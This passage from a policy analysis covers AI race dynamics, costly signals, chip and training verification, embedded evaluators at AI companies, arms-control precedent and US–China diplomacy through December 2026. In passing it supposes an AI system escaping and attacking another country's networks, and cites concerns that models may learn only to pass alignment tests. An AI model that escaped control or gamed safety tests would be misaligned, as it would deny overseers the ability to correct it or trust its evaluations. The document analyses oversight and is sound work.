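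The curse also matters less once a rival is committed to building superintelligence, because another developer's choice no longer determines whether anyone goes ahead. That choice can change only who is likely to win and how much everyone hurries, as in the test for joining.

Rendall and colleagues describe a helpful counterpart to the curse. If one country works out how to make AI safe and shares the method, others are likely to adopt it, since none of them wants to lose control of it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

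A developer may need to stay near the frontier to discover such methods, but it does not have to win. In the example of the newcomer, joining the race raised the winner's expected safety level by 0.06, before subtracting the effect of added pressure. A shared method that raised the rival's safety level from 0.6 to 0.7 would add 0.10, even if the rival was certain to win.

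## What would let each side check the other

A developer that says it is careful tells its rivals very little, because a careless developer would say the same. To convince them, it has to do something a careless developer would avoid, or let outsiders see enough to judge for themselves.

### Signals that a reckless rival would not send

A costly signal is an act that shows good intentions because a party with bad intentions would lose too much by doing it. Andrew Kydd, whose work on spirals explained how arming can breed justified suspicion, studied how such signals can build trust in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), with the end of the Cold War as his main case. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without waiting for the West to do the same. The Soviet Union would have needed those tanks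 to invade Western Europe, but not to keep itself safe, because it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

As in Kydd's model of spirals, a signal has to require a sacrifice too large for an aggressive state to copy, but small enough that a peaceful state would dare to make it. A simplified version of his reasoning, in which two developers race in two stages, shows where these limits come from. The invented numbers below are what one developer would gain if a single stage decided everything.

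| | Careful developer | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 3 |
| It races, rival holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, rival races | 1 | 1 |

The developer can signal that it is trustworthy by holding back alone in the first stage. Its rival then trusts it and holds back in the second stage. Without the signal, both race throughout.

Let α be the first stage's share of the total stakes. A developer of either type that holds back alone in that stage gets 1 instead of 2, so it loses α. Being trusted in the second stage raises a careful developer's payoff from 2 to 5, because it holds back too, and a reckless one's from 2 to 4, because it races while its rival waits. These gains of 3 and 2 are multiplied by the remaining share, 1 − α. A careful developer therefore sends the signal if α is below 3(1 − α), which means below 75 percent. A reckless one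 sends it if α is below 2(1 − α), which means below about 67 percent. The rival can tell the two types apart only if the signal puts between 67 and 75 percent of the stakes at risk.

That range shrinks as the developer's fear of its rival grows, so signals are least useful to the rivals who most need reassurance. With a 25 percent chance that the rival will race in the second stage regardless, the range is 60 to 67 percent. With a 50 percent chance, the range disappears, because a careful developer would no longer risk more than a reckless one.

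### Which AI actions qualify

Delaying a model is, in principle, a good signal that a developer cares about safety, because lost time hurts a developer focused on winning more than one that wants the time for safety work. But outsiders could not easily confirm Anthropic's delay in November, and investors may even have rewarded it.

Publishing failures is embarrassing, especially for a developer with many of them. But a careless developer can publish two failures, keep twenty secret, and look candid. A disclosure is much more informative if someone else can check whether it is complete.

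Admitting inspectors comes closest to the signal Kydd's theory requires, because a developer that keeps its promises loses only some privacy, while one that breaks them gets caught. Inspections also need not weaken the developer much, provided the inspectors can keep its secrets. But if the developer controls what the inspectors see, inviting them is no longer a good signal, because a careless developer could do the same without being caught.

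### Counting chips and inspecting training

Verification is any way for one party to check that another is keeping a promise. In AI, hardware may be the easiest thing to verify. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that countries can probably see a good deal of one another's frontier work now, because it requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

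After one side finds the other's data center, it still has to work out what the chips inside are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let companies keep running existing models but forbid large-scale training. Training a large model usually requires huge numbers of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas answering a user's question takes far fewer chips. The draft therefore suggests limiting how quickly chips can communicate. Monitors outside a data center could also get clues from its power use, heat and network traffic. The draft's precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements its nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

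Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a banned project used 1 percent of a country's registered chips, and inspecting any one of the project's chips would expose it, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the project. These checks would miss any chips that the country had never registered, so smuggling and secret factories are a bigger problem than the number of chips.

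Hardware checks show how much a developer could train, but not how carefully it trains. To judge that care, inspectors need to see training records, safety tests and how staff respond to bad results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that many such methods require substantial access to data centers. It recommends building AI data centers apart from other computing and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

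Some promises would still be hard to check. If a developer promises to monitor every copy of a model, for example, the other side needs to know that the developer can't run an unmonitored copy elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that checking this might require new chips, or existing ones fitted with a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure.

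Whistle-blowers and interviews need no new technology, so they are likely to be critical if governments need verification soon, according to the same survey. An employee can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as a manager ignoring a warning. But an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance where speaking out can end a career or lead to prison. An agreement that relied on whistle-blowers would therefore reveal more about the country that protected them best.

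Governments also check on each other by spying. Barnett and Scher point out that rivals can deter each other from racing only if security is strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress. As companies protect their models better, their rivals will know less about them unless inspections replace spying.

### Evaluators inside the companies

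Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with access to an AI company similar to that of its employees. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only finished models that were about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is using it internally, and the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring. Apollo, a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, says that testing the finished model could not have caught problems like those in the Hugging Face incident, because they arose earlier in development.

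Rival companies can let the same evaluator examine their models. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team had started work. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four groups, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

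| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
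| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The details of METR's team come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also planned to propose, by December 15, ways governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

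Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Other researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

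At OpenAI, METR looks for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire examines what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the four agreements and thinks they may satisfy the White House Accord, but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the access that employees have.

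### Whether a foreign government would trust them

METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value of this access and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have been unlikely to publish that view if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

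On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers could see METR's broad conclusions but had to take much of the evidence for them on trust.

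Some Americans do not trust METR to that extent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building with some of them. He writes that an accountant with ties that close would usually have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it is not captured, but does not show that it has authority independent of Anthropic.

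A Chinese official would have further doubts because METR is American, Anthropic invited it, and the redactions would keep Chinese developers, among others, from catching up. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls on China. An American official would have similar doubts about Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek, since DeepSeek commissioned it.

A foreign government would have more reason to trust inspectors it had helped to choose. But American and Chinese companies would each fear that inspectors from the other country might steal their methods. One compromise would be a team from countries that both sides accept. The team could see the evidence but report only whether each developer had kept its promises. Its members would need the technical skill to judge the evidence, and few people outside the leading companies have it.

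### Information about capability and about precautions

Inspection could also make a race worse, because developers that learn they are close in capability may cut corners. This risk comes from learning about a rival's capability, which is different from learning about its precautions.

The earlier extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model can separate these effects. Suppose an honest inspector could correct its two developers, which have little enmity but wrongly doubt each other's precautions. If each developer knows only its own capability, as is roughly true of real developers, the risk of disaster starts at 60 percent. It falls to 44 percent if the inspector reveals only precautions, 53 percent if only capabilities, and 19 percent if both. If neither developer knew any capability, even its own, revealing precautions alone would remove the risk, while revealing capabilities alone would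 double it.

The result is less encouraging for the most hostile rivals. Evidence of good precautions does not reassure them, and publishing capabilities can still raise the risk. Two hostile governments might therefore do better to agree first on what neither will build.

Inspectors can sometimes report on precautions without revealing much about capability. An inspector could confirm, without describing what a new model can do, that Anthropic waited 14 days before using it for capability research. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its training records, a short code that would no longer match the records if someone altered them. An inspector could later check the records against the fingerprint without publishing the records or the model.

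Other precautions reveal more about what a developer's models can do. A developer that suddenly adds strong protections against misuse in biology has probably found that its new model could help make a weapon. METR's report on acceleration was mostly about capability, so a rival that read it could conclude it needed to hurry.

### Missiles that inspectors could count

Arms control offers a precedent for inspection between rivals that distrusted each other. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Because the Soviet Union gave up more missiles, its reductions were also a credible signal of its commitment to the treaty.

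The United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to the other's bases to count missiles and watch them being destroyed. The Americans also kept a permanent team outside a missile plant in the Soviet city of Votkinsk, and the Soviets kept one outside a plant in Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed X-ray equipment to tell the two apart. The 1972 convention on biological weapons, by contrast, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

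Missiles were much easier to inspect than AI is. They were large and had no civilian use, and because the treaty banned the whole class, finding a single hidden one would have proved a violation. AI chips are legal and have many ordinary uses. An AI agreement would be easier to check if it set a similarly clear limit, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, than if it required developers to train at a responsible pace.

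Inspectors of AI might have less room for error than arms control inspectors had in the 1980s, if Aschenbrenner is right that a little cheating would matter more with AI.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked for 13 years, until they ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The inspections could not settle the dispute because they had ended before the missile appeared.

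### Is any check good enough?

Sceptics argue that AI is too easy to hide and too hard to measure. Someone can copy a model's weights onto a few drives. Better methods may let a developer do with 1,000 chips what once took 10,000, so a limit on the number of chips could become useless. And if the winner of the race takes everything, a single undetected violation could decide who wins.

A deeper objection is that inspectors may not know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An honest inspector with complete access could therefore certify a dangerous model as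 safe.

Cotra's objection applies to some promises more than others. Inspectors cannot yet confirm that a model is safe, but they can confirm that a company has not begun a training run, that it has waited 14 days, or that 100 people have moved to safety work. They could therefore check compliance with an agreement to pause or slow down, but not yet with one that let each developer continue once it had proved its model safe.

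A check can also be useful without being perfect. In the earlier pause-or-race example, each government thought its own project 80 percent safe and its rival's 40 percent safe. To pause itself, it needed to be 86 percent sure that its rival would pause. Suppose that if one government breaks the pause, inspectors have a probability *d* of catching it early enough for the other to rejoin the race on equal terms.

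Racing alone was worth 0.80 to the cheat, but if inspectors catch it, both sides race and it gets only 0.50. The other side gets 0.50 too, instead of the 0.20 it would get if it were still pausing. A government should therefore pause if it thinks its rival will pause with a probability above 0.3(1 − *d*)/0.35:

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
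| 50% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 9% |

Inspection makes the pause easier to keep even though each government still believes it is the responsible one.

Being able to detect cheating can change the type of game. Governments that think themselves 90 percent safe and their rivals 30 percent safe are in a prisoner's dilemma if they can't catch each other cheating. If they have a better than 13 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, they are back in a trust dilemma, because cheating is no longer worth the risk.

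Inspections only help if they catch violations in time. Finding a violation after six months is no use if three months' progress decides the race, and the faster AI improves, the less time inspectors have. False alarms matter too, since a wrong accusation could end a pause that both sides were keeping. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an eventual halt, therefore want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and stop AI, before deciding whether to use it. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build one together, though each would have to accept monitoring of its own projects.

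### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Diplomacy between the United States and China had not reached the stage of inspection. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before President Trump hosted President Xi in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay.

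If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning through an incident channel could stop Chinese officials from treating the accident as an act of war. The channel would also give each government some evidence of the other's honesty, because either might notice an incident the other had failed to report. But it would depend on what each side chose to disclose, and it wouldn't let either government inspect the other's laboratories.

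Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

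The two accounts are compatible, but they commit neither country to anything the other could check. An unwritten agreement is especially weak because each side can later remember it differently. Even a written promise of human control would be hard to verify. An inspector who saw a person approve an AI's recommendation could not tell whether that person had considered it.

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the prime minister's office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

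In early December, the compact was still a British proposal, with no agreed text or signatories. Because the United States and China both belong to the G20, the compact could bring them into the same agreement without either having to accept the other's plan. Its independent checks are the part closest to inspection. Whether they reassure anyone would depend on terms governments had yet to negotiate, including who would choose the inspectors and whether they could enter a data center.
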